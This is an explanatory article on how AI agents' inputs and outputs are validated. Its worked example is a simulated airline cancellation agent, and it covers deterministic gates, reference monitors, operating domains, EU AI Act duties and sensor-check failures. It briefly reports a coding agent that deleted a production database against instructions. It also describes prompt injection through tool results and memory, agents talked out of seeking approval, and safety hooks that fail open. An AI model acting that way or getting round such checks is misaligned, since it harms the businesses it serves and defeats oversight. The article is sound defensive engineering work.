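# Validating what enters and leaves an AI agent: the division of work between the model and the software around it

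## What an agent's boundary is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads information, chooses what to do next and acts through other software. An agent can cancel a flight or delete a file, so a mistake by the model can do more damage than a wrong sentence on a screen. Engineers therefore check the text and data going into the model and whatever comes out. The agent's boundary is the full set of points at which information enters the model or the model's output reaches a person, a tool or another system. Much of the design work there is choosing which decisions the model makes and which ones ordinary software makes regardless of the model's output.

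### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text and cannot look up a booking. To make an agent, developers run the model inside another program, which many of them call a harness. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, uses "harness" to mean the software that supplies the core loop and the execution logic.

The harness starts the loop by assembling a prompt from the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, and sending it to the model. The model returns text that is either a reply to the user or a tool call, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) summarises the design. A tool call is a structured request, with named arguments, for software to carry out an action. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the result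 to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. When the model returns a reply instead, the harness shows it to the user and waits.

The model only writes a request, which the harness either carries out or doesn't, so the model never touches the database itself. An action can therefore be checked after the model requests it and before the harness carries it out. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) bases its account of reliability on this split, in which the model proposes actions and the surrounding architecture validates, carries out, limits and records them. Its example agent has a planner (usually the model), a router that matches each planned action to a permitted tool, a gateway that checks arguments before anything runs, a verifier, a memory and a supervisor that can stop the whole agent. A small agent may combine several of these in one program.

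The model has less memory than a conversation suggests. Within a session, it can use earlier content only if the harness puts that content back into the prompt each time the model runs. Anything kept longer sits in a separate store, which the harness writes to and later reads from. Nowaczyk wants that store to record each item's provenance, meaning where it came from, such as the user, a company database or an outside email.

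### One cancellation, step by step

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds such agents. The agent has six tools that read the airline's database and six that change it, including one that cancels a reservation.

The agent also has a policy, meaning written rules on what it may do, which in this case is plain English in the system prompt. If the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip, the agent may cancel when one of these conditions holds:

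- the passenger booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

The policy also carries a warning: the cancellation tool does not check any of this, so the agent must.

Suppose a passenger writes at 15:00 on 15 May that they booked an economy ticket the day before and want to cancel it. The model first outputs a question asking for the reservation number. The passenger supplies it, the model outputs a tool call to fetch the reservation, and the harness runs the call. The call returns a record of an economy ticket without insurance, booked at 18:00 on 13 May.

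The prompt contains two accounts of when the passenger booked. According to the database, 45 hours have passed since the booking and none of the four conditions holds, so the correct output is a polite refusal. But the model might use the passenger's account, or get the subtraction wrong, and output a call to the cancellation tool. The harness would run that call, because it is well formed and both the tool and the reservation exist.

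Models break rules of this kind, though less often than they used to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, running each task five times. The most recent models had markedly lower violation rates, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common failure in every model. The evidence is limited because another language model judged the results and only 26 of the 50 tasks were usable, as earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Sierra has since added a broad set of corrections to the benchmark.

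Those results also hold only within the agent's operating domain, which is the stated set of tasks, users, data and conditions its developers designed and tested it for. Here, the domain is ordinary booking requests at one fictional airline with an accurate database.

### Where information enters and leaves

*Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists five ways into an agent. Its list of ways out is about leaks of sensitive data and omits tool calls, which another chapter covers, so the table adds them. The simulated airline has only some of these crossing points, and the remaining examples come from an imagined, fuller deployment.

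| Direction | Crossing point | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| In | User messages | The passenger's claim to have booked yesterday |
| In | Tool results | The reservation record |
| In | Retrieved documents | A web page on refund rules |
| In | Memory | A note saved during an earlier chat |
| In | Messages from other agents | A report from an agent that handles refunds |
| Out | Text to people | A refusal, or a promise of a refund |
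| Out | Tool calls | The request to cancel the reservation |
| Out | Writes to memory | A note for the next chat |
| Out | Messages to other agents | A request to the refunds agent |
| Out | Logs | A transcript with the passenger's name and card details |

The developer's instructions also enter the model, but the company writes them and can review them in advance. It cannot do that with the five inputs in the table. All five end up as text in the same prompt, so prompt injection (text in an agent's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction) can arrive through any of them. Teams tend to check what the user types and trust the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* says that one unchecked input is enough for an injection to get in, and that the input teams most often miss is retrieved outside content.

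Some of an agent's outputs later become inputs. The agent reads back notes it wrote to memory, and other agents receive the messages it sends. A false statement that gets through once can therefore return looking like the company's own data, unless someone has recorded where it came from.

The exits also differ in how far anyone can undo what passes through them. *Kairos* (2026) describes a security monitor that intercepts every event in both directions. The monitor can hold changes to stored data in a staging area and discard them, but a message to an outside party is irreversible once sent. Kairos does not hold the agent's replies to its own user, because harm done by text is outside its scope. An airline could hardly make the same choice, since a customer may act on a refund that the agent promised by mistake.

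### Instructions and checks

The 24-hour rule in the example is an instruction in a prompt, which the model will usually follow. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, says a model may fail to follow an instruction under pressure, late in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file that contains a prompt injection. The guide calls instructions the wrong tool for preventing things that must never happen and says that "a real guardrail needs to be deterministic". This is a vendor's advice, not an experiment, but it fits the airline results, where violations became rarer without disappearing.

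A deterministic check is ordinary code that always returns the same result for the same input and state. The airline could write one in a few lines that read the booking time from the database, compare it with the clock, look up the cabin and the flight's status, and return an error if no condition holds. A gate is a deterministic check that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs, and the airline could put this one in front of its cancellation tool. A passenger cannot get past the gate by persuasion, because the code does not take the conversation as input.

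The insurance condition is harder to check than the dates, because whether "my father has gone into hospital" counts as a covered reason depends on what the words mean. For such judgments, developers can use a learned checker, which is a classifier or language model that judges another model's inputs or outputs. In AWS's version, the developer describes a forbidden topic in up to 1,000 characters, and a language model estimates whether a text falls under it. For some filters, the service can return a confidence score instead of a verdict, and the developer decides how much confidence is enough to act on.

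The same mechanism can run both kinds of check. Claude Code has "hooks", which the harness runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can run a script or put a question to a Claude model. The harness runs either check without fail, but only the script's verdict is deterministic.

Any check can make two kinds of error. A false block rejects something legitimate, and a miss accepts something the check should have rejected. Deterministic checks can make both errors. For example, a gate that reads the clock in the wrong time zone will make the same mistake every day. *Kairos* gives a more basic reason why a monitor limited to yes or no must err on one side. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody wrote down beforehand.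 False blocks can also lead to misses. AWS warns that over-broad filters erode users' trust and push teams to weaken the filters or switch them off.

A check fails closed if the action stops when the check itself breaks, and fails open if the action goes ahead. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default, though a developer can set a hook to block on failure. A hook script blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2. If the script crashes with some other error code and no valid output, the call normally proceeds. A bug in a safety script may therefore let through the calls it was meant to block, producing only an error notice.

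If the airline's gate failed closed, it would block every cancellation while the booking database was down, even for passengers clearly entitled to one. A gate that failed open would allow any cancellation the model issued during that time. A sensible airline would probably fail closed and add a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted behaviour that a system switches to when a check rejects its main controller. Here the fallback could be handing the passenger to a member of staff.

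### The security principles behind the design

The idea of putting a small trusted checker next to a large untrusted program is about fifty years older than language-model agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why this was unsafe. Operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Nobody had a practical way to show that so much code had no flaws.

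Anderson's panel based its plan on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if need be. If all three conditions hold, flaws elsewhere matter much less, because faulty code still cannot reach anything that its user could not. The argument applies fairly directly to agents. Engineers cannot rule out bad decisions by inspecting a language model's billions of numerical parameters, but they can inspect every line of a twenty-line gate.

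Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, several of which are now common in writing on agents.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective part small and simple enough to inspect. Inspection is necessary because normal users don't try unwanted ways in, so normal use doesn't reveal them.

*Complete mediation* requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of systems that save time by reusing an earlier result, because the authority may have changed since then. For example, an airline agent can look up a booking 23 hours into a 24-hour cancellation window, chat with the passenger for an hour and a half, and then cancel based on the earlier lookup, after the window has closed. A gate that checks the time when the agent calls the cancellation tool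 avoids this mistake.

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident. An agent that answers questions about baggage does not need the cancellation tool, so the harness can leave that tool out rather than gate it.

A system with *fail-safe defaults* refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake then tends to block legitimate access, and people complain. If the system grants access by default, the same mistake lets something through and may go unnoticed.

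Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished protection from preventing mistakes. They wrote that a safeguard users can deliberately bypass may be very useful against accidents but has little value as protection. A rule in a system prompt is this kind of safeguard.

Current work on agents adopts this vocabulary in full. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern. Aircraft and car engineers use a related idea, the safety envelope, which is the set of states or actions to which a separate mechanism limits an automated system.

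*Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing an agent's permissions. Its reference monitor checks each proposed tool call and is meant to stop violations even when the agent proposes them on purpose. According to the paper, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. It can also follow its rules correctly and still allow a message to go to the wrong address if the directory it consults has been corrupted. The airline's gate has the same weakness. If the database holds the wrong booking time, the gate will correctly apply the 24-hour rule to that time and cancel the wrong ticket.

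## Which decisions belong to the model and which to the software around it

A gate can enforce only the rules developers write, and to write good rules they must first decide what the agent is for. They therefore need to state its operating domain. They can then ask which decisions within that domain need a language model and which a few lines of code would make more reliably.

### Stating the operating domain

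The idea of an "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for the field, defines it as the set of conditions for which engineers designed a particular driving system, which can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic. For example, a vehicle's domain might be limited to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A separate ISO standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, gives engineers a common hierarchy of conditions and a format for describing a domain.

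Stating the conditions a safety claim covers makes the claim testable. Safety researchers at the University of York want developers to show that a vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. Developers who can't show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to narrow the conditions.

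A system can briefly lose a condition it requires without counting as outside its operating limits. SAE International gives the example of a motorway driving system that needs visible lane lines. It can drive through a short stretch of faded lines by relying on a digital map and the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it alerts the user to take over.

An agent's domain needs different headings, because its surroundings are mostly data and software. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) is a method in which subject experts and developers design an agent together. They specify which knowledge the agent should treat as authoritative, which tools it may use and for what, and how it handles errors and partial results. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) divides an agent's surroundings into the material that informs it, the systems it acts on, and a separate area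 for verification and approval. For the airline agent, a domain statement could look like this, with invented figures:

| Heading | Inside the domain | How the airline detects departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Booking, changing and cancelling flights; questions about baggage | A learned checker labels each request |
| Users | Passengers logged in to their own accounts | Code checks the login session |
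| Data sources | The booking database, the fare table and the airline's published rules | Code checks that each source answers and is up to date |
| Tools | Six that look things up and six that change bookings | The harness rejects any other tool name |
| Amounts | Refunds up to $500 per booking and $1,000 per passenger per month | Code adds up refunds in the payment ledger |
| Conditions | Days on which the airline cancels under 5% of its flights | Code reads the operations system |

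Code can monitor the login, the database and the tools, but it can't detect when the user's task changes. A passenger might begin by cancelling a flight and end by asking whether the airline owes compensation for a missed funeral. Code would detect no problem, because only the meaning of the conversation has changed.

The model may notice the change, but the airline shouldn't count on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with government cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, explains that developers typically train language models to produce output that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. Limiting the agent's tools gives firmer protection. An agent that strays into compensation law may still give bad advice, but it cannot pay compensation if the harness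 has no tool for that.

The distinction between a lapse and a departure also applies to agents. The agent should retry after a single failed database lookup, but ten minutes of failures should count as leaving the domain. The agent then needs a safe state to stop in. For a car, SAE International calls this a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The airline agent can usually leave the booking as it is and pass the conversation to staff. But if it stops halfway through a rebooking, after releasing the old seat, the passenger has no seat, so the airline has to treat releasing the old seat and booking the new one as a single step.

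All this is feasible because the airline agent does one job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such domain-specific agents with general-purpose ones, which may control a whole desktop or run any command. Of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks it reviewed, 61% set no requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% set only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only a few had rules precise enough to verify, and all of those were for domain-specific agents.

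### When to move a decision out of the model

Four questions help to decide whether code should take over a decision.

Code can make a decision when recorded facts settle it. The database shows whether a passenger has already flown part of a trip, so code can apply the rule against cancelling such trips. No database shows whether a passenger's reason for cancelling is good. Hong and colleagues examined the rules in τ²-Bench, which includes the simulated airline, and two other benchmarks. They judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the tool call itself. These figures probably overstate how much code could enforce in practice, because the researchers had to choose benchmarks with precisely written rules, and many companies rely on habits that nobody has written down.

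Software can check an action more easily when the action is structured. A call to the cancellation tool contains a reservation number in a known place, so code can compare it with the database. Ordinary code has no reliable way to tell whether a sentence such as "we'll see you right" promises a refund.

The division of decisions also depends on how much harm an error would do and whether it can be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that made this decision itself could be persuaded not to ask. A wrongly recorded meal preference, by contrast, is easy to fix and may not justify an approval step.

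Whether the model or the software should supply a piece of information depends partly on who holds the authoritative data. If the airline holds it, the gate should fetch it directly. If the cancellation tool accepted a booking time as an argument, the model might fill it in from the passenger's mistaken account, and the gate would then check the wrong time. A better tool accepts only the reservation number and looks up the time itself. If the passenger is the only authority, as with which flight they want to cancel, a language model is well suited to asking them.

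For five of the airline's decisions, the answers come out as follows:

| Decision | Do records settle it? | Structured action? | Cost of an error | Who holds the data? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a request | No | No | Low, if the agent confirms before acting | The passenger | Model |
| Checking identity | Yes | Yes | High, because nobody can take back leaked personal data | The login system | Software |
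| Applying a fare rule | Yes, for dates, cabin and flight status | Yes | Medium, because the airline may have resold the seat | The booking database | Software |
| Keeping a spending total | Yes | Yes | Grows with every refund | The payment ledger | Software |
| Judging a hardship claim | No | Only the refund at the end | High for some passengers | The passenger, or a hospital or employer | Staff, using facts the model gathers |

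Interpreting the request belongs to the model, but a misinterpretation can pass every check in the software. If a passenger with two refundable bookings wants to cancel the one to Denver and the model picks the one to Dallas, the call is well formed and the fare rule allows it. Only the passenger can catch this mistake, so the agent should read the details back and wait for confirmation before cancelling.

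The identity check guards against the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. The airline agent can access every booking, but a passenger can access only their own. If the agent decided from the conversation who owned a booking, a stranger who gave the right surname and reservation number might persuade it that the booking was theirs. The login system can instead give the passenger's identity to the harness, which attaches it to every tool call and does not let the model alter it. The gate then compares that identity with the booking's owner.

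Spending needs a running total because refunds that are each acceptable can add up to too much. Four refunds of $300 are each within a limit of $500 per booking, but together they exceed the monthly limit of $1,000. Earlier refunds might not be in the model's context if they took place in other conversations. The total should also include refunds still in progress, or refunds in two simultaneous chats could both use the same remaining allowance.

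The hardship claim is the hardest to divide neatly between the model and the software. The airline might sometimes refund bereaved passengers whose tickets don't qualify. In that case, the model can ask for the relevant documents and summarise them for a member of staff, and a gate can still cap the refund. Developers should be wary of having the model fill in a "hardship confirmed" field and writing a gate that requires the field to be true. That check is deterministic, but its result depends entirely on the model's own judgement.

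### Strict and fuzzy policies

A company's agent usually has to follow many policies at once, from privacy rules to tone of voice. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM security researcher Baracaldo (2026) sorts these policies on two scales. The first is how precisely someone can define the policy, from strict to fuzzy, and the second is how firmly a mechanism enforces it. Hard enforcement is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, while soft enforcement depends on a machine-learning model and may fail.

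Simple code can enforce a strict rule, such as a list of forbidden words, but a fuzzy one, such as "prevent hateful speech", needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both pairings sound and sometimes recommends using them together. Only soft methods exist for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. She accepts them as the best available, even though failures can endanger vulnerable people. She also describes a middle way in which software divides a complicated instruction into small steps, checks the model's work on each one and has it redone if necessary.

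She mainly criticizes strict rules with soft enforcement, where the developer puts a precise rule in a prompt and relies on the model to follow it. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In her leading example, a coding agent deleted a production database (the live one a business depends on) despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access control on the database could have prevented that. She puts the airline policy from the original τ-bench in the same category. She doesn't object to such prompts as guidance. An airline can describe the 24-hour rule in the prompt to help the model give passengers the right answer, and also enforce the rule with a gate.

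Baracaldo's third consideration is where enforcement happens. She compares a language model to a doughnut whose hole is its security gap. Further training may shrink the hole, but the model remains a single layer of defence, and asking it to guard itself does not add another. For the other layers, she recommends an older design from access control, in which one component intercepts each action, another decides whether to allow it, and a separate store holds the policies. An airline with this design could change a fare rule without changing the agent.

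The scheme is useful for spotting badly matched rules, but it comes from a position paper with no experiments, and several of the tools Baracaldo describes are IBM's. Placing a policy on the first scale also takes judgement. She treats "remove Social Security numbers and names" as a concrete rule that pattern-matching code can enforce. Pattern matching works for the numbers, which have a fixed format, but it can't determine whether "Paris" is a passenger or a destination. Her scales also don't measure harm, so a company can't use them to decide which mismatch to fix first. It can use the agencies' ranking by impact and reversibility for that.

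Policies can also conflict. One might forbid an agent from sending emails while another requires it to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Older access-control systems settle such conflicts with explicit rules about which policy takes priority. Baracaldo considers the problem still unsolved for agents, where hard and soft policies have to work together.

### The case for leaving more to the model

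Some people would leave more decisions to the model, arguing that fixed rules fail in unforeseen cases and a capable model handles exceptions better. Suppose the airline's website is down for the last two hours of a passenger's 24-hour cancellation window, and the passenger writes in ten minutes after the window closes. A sensible employee would cancel the ticket, but the gate blocks the cancellation because nobody thought to write a rule about outages. Many situations like this will come up, and the people writing the airline's rules will foresee only some of them.

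Models are getting better at following rules without software checks to enforce them. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the share of τ²-Bench runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%, and both models are now well behind the best available. If that trend continues, software checks might eventually block more legitimate actions than the mistakes they prevent would justify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that static permission checks often fail to capture the context of an agent's decisions.

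That warning is weaker support than it looks, because the agencies are concerned about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up. Their remedy is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for, which a gate already provides.

Hong and colleagues argue that better models are not enough for a company with a lot to lose. Such a company wants to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even when someone is trying to cause them, and a lower average failure rate doesn't establish that. This seems right for the airline. If the agent can waive the fare rules, every passenger with a non-refundable ticket has a reason to argue with it, and some will keep trying until an argument works. Hong and colleagues also found that gates did not reduce the share of tasks their agents completed.

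Rules can include exceptions too. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" policies in hospitals, under which an emergency doctor may open a patient's chart without being that patient's usual physician. The airline could likewise extend the cancellation window by the length of any website outage, which code can read from a log. Staff can handle the exceptions nobody foresaw, and better models would help by preparing those cases well. The airline might also let a trusted model grant small exceptions on its own, up to a total that code enforces.

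The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents, because nobody can list their tasks in advance. Baracaldo discusses Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each situation and deterministic code enforces it. The agent cannot persuade the code to make an exception, but the policy may be wrong, since a model wrote it. For these agents, a company may have to rely more on the model's judgement or give the agent less access.

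### Who builds and maintains the checks

Three parties usually share the work. A model developer trains the language model, an integrator builds the agent around it, and a deployer puts the agent to use. The model developer can make the model better at following instructions and harder to manipulate, but can't build the airline's gate because it doesn't know the fare rules and has no access to the booking database. The integrator can build the gate, but only the airline, as the deployer, knows when a fare rule changes, so the contract between the integrator and the airline should specify who updates the code and how soon.

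*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* divides responsibility similarly among developers, vendors and operators. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners aim their design advice mainly at developers, who should put security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system and give each agent its own cryptographic identity. Developers and vendors share responsibility for validating inputs, restricting agents to approved tools, and making it possible to restore an earlier version. Vendors and operators should set limits that the agent cannot override and widen its access in stages. Once the agent is running, they should monitor it and keep testing whether it can get around its safeguards.

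The agencies also want developers to repeat their evaluations throughout an agent's development and under different conditions, including with a different model. The airline would be wise to keep repeating them after launch, since a new model may misread requests that the old one understood. For now, the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying refunds and handling passengers' personal data arguably fall outside that recommendation.

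This guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its relevant requirements, in Article 15, apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. One group of these, listed in Annex III, includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. That group would probably include an agent that screened the airline's job applicants, but not an ordinary booking agent.

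The provider of a high-risk system must satisfy Article 15. The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use or outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its interactions with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this resilience. The system's instructions must also declare how accurate it is. The explanatory Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system operating outside "certain predetermined boundaries", which are similar to an operating domain.

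Article 26(4) requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An airline using a recruitment agent would therefore have to consider what applicant data it supplies. The paragraph does not mention checking individual inputs for errors or hidden instructions, so that work seems to fall mainly on the provider under Article 15. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

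One company can have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. The Act's definition of a provider, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An airline that hired a contractor to build its recruitment agent and then ran it under its own brand would be both.

Neither article applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's transparency rules have applied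 since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These rules do cover the booking agent, so its provider must make sure passengers know they are dealing with an AI system unless that is already obvious.

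## Checking data and sensor readings before the model uses them

Moving a decision from the model into code helps little if the code reads bad data. A booking time may be out of date, or a sensor may keep sending plausible readings after a bird has bent it. Developers can catch many such faults with six kinds of check, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from machines with sensors, where engineers have used them for decades and investigators have published detailed accounts of failures.

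### Type, unit and range

A type check tests whether a value is the kind the program expects, such as a date or a whole number, so it rejects "next Tuesday" in a date field. An amount in euros still passes where the program expects dollars, because both are numbers. A careful developer therefore stores the unit with each value and rejects any value that lacks one. Times need a time zone for the same reason. A mistyped number, such as 500 instead of 50, passes both the type check and the unit check.

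A range check tests whether a value falls between a minimum and a maximum, so it would reject a fare of minus $40. The check takes one line of code. Choosing the limits is harder, and they may stop being right when conditions change.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a single conversion in the unit that measured the rocket's movements. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight, so the value no longer fitted and the conversion failed.

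The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and reasoned that the other three, including this one, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had tested that reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. He recommended that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its limits, much like a stated operating domain.

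The computer detected the failed conversion, which was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, but its response destroyed the rocket. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. The backup ran identical software and had already failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions. A type check on that message might have stopped the flight computer from steering by it, though the rocket would still have had no working guidance.

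### Freshness and plausibility

A freshness check compares a reading's timestamp with the current time and rejects anything too old. The limit depends on how fast the measured value can change. An aircraft's heading may be out of date within a second, while a baggage allowance may hold for months. The check catches broken connections and forgotten copies of old data, but it misses old data with a new timestamp. If a server stamps each message with the time it was sent, the last reading from a frozen sensor will look new indefinitely. Developers can avoid this by recording when the sensor took the measurement. They can also flag a reading that never changes when normal noise should make it vary.

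Plausibility checks use knowledge of how the world works. For example, a car cannot go from 30 to 90 mph in a tenth of a second, even though both speeds are within range. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts longer than ten seconds. The rule applies to the network's output, but engineers can write the same kind of rule for a sensor. The ten-second wait avoids alarms over brief errors that the steering would correct anyway, but it also delays the reaction to real problems.

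Plausibility checks are weak against constant errors. A sensor that always reads 20 degrees too high still rises and falls in a natural way.

### Agreement between independent sources

An error of this kind contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018. The aircraft had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when that angle was high, used only one of the sensors. That sensor was a badly calibrated replacement whose readings differed from the other sensor's by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

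The aircraft checked its sensors only for electrical faults. According to the review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), a computer labelled a reading "valid" if the sensor's circuit was working. A bent or badly calibrated sensor can still have a working circuit, and the FAA calls such a sensor's output "valid erroneous" data. The cockpit display could also warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

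Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose that figure to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. When the sensors agree closely enough, the software uses the median of the two readings and its own previous result, so that one erratic sensor has little effect. For example, if the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 2 and 6, it uses 3.

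When two sources disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong, so the new software turns MCAS off instead of picking a sensor. With three sources, software can use the two that agree.

The comparison also needs both sensors to be working. If the computer detects an electrical fault in one, MCAS continues with the other alone. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could still make only one nose-down movement, of at most 2.5 degrees.

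Agreement between sources is good evidence only when they could have failed independently. Ariane 5's two inertial reference units ran the same faulty software on separate hardware. Two company databases that copy from the same feed will agree even when the feed is wrong.

### Resemblance to the training data

A correct reading can still cause errors if it is unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, a network trained on summer images may misread a sharp, accurate photograph of a snowy runway.

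Developers can start by listing the conditions in which a model works. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, extend the runway design to choose between several networks. They test each one in a flight simulator and turn the results into rules. In one example, the monitor may switch to a second network if all of these hold:

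- the local time is after 11:00;
- the image has been fuzzier than a set limit for ten seconds;
- that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.

If no network suits the conditions, the monitor switches to a fallback. Engineers can easily read and test such rules, but the rules cover only conditions that someone thought to measure. In one training set that He and Schumann examined, the aircraft always drove down the runway in a typical way, so the data did not cover an aircraft joining the runway halfway along.

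Statistical methods can look for unfamiliar inputs without a list of conditions. One standard method is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for the new input, and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. With a single measurement, D is the number of standard deviations between that measurement and its average.

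The method is more useful when measurements are related. Suppose an airline records the number of passengers and the total price of each booking, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. A booking two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2. A booking two above on passengers but two below on price has a distance of about 9, because large groups rarely pay so little. Separate range checks set at three standard deviations would accept both bookings.

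To set the cut-off, engineers can calculate D for a fresh set of legitimate inputs and choose a value that only a small share of them, such as 2%, exceed. For photographs or text, they usually apply the formula to numbers computed inside a neural network, because it is hard to tell what an image shows from individual pixels.

An input can have a small distance and still be unlike the training data. For example, if half the training photographs show daylight and half show night, a photograph taken at dusk may lie close to the average while resembling neither group. A large distance means that the developers have little evidence about how the model will behave, though its output may still be correct.

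### Why most alarms can be false

A 2% rate of false alarms sounds low, but it can swamp the correct ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the operating domain, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Inside the domain | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
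| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are correct. Catching every unfamiliar input would raise that share to only 4.8%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about 1 in 1,000 legitimate inputs.

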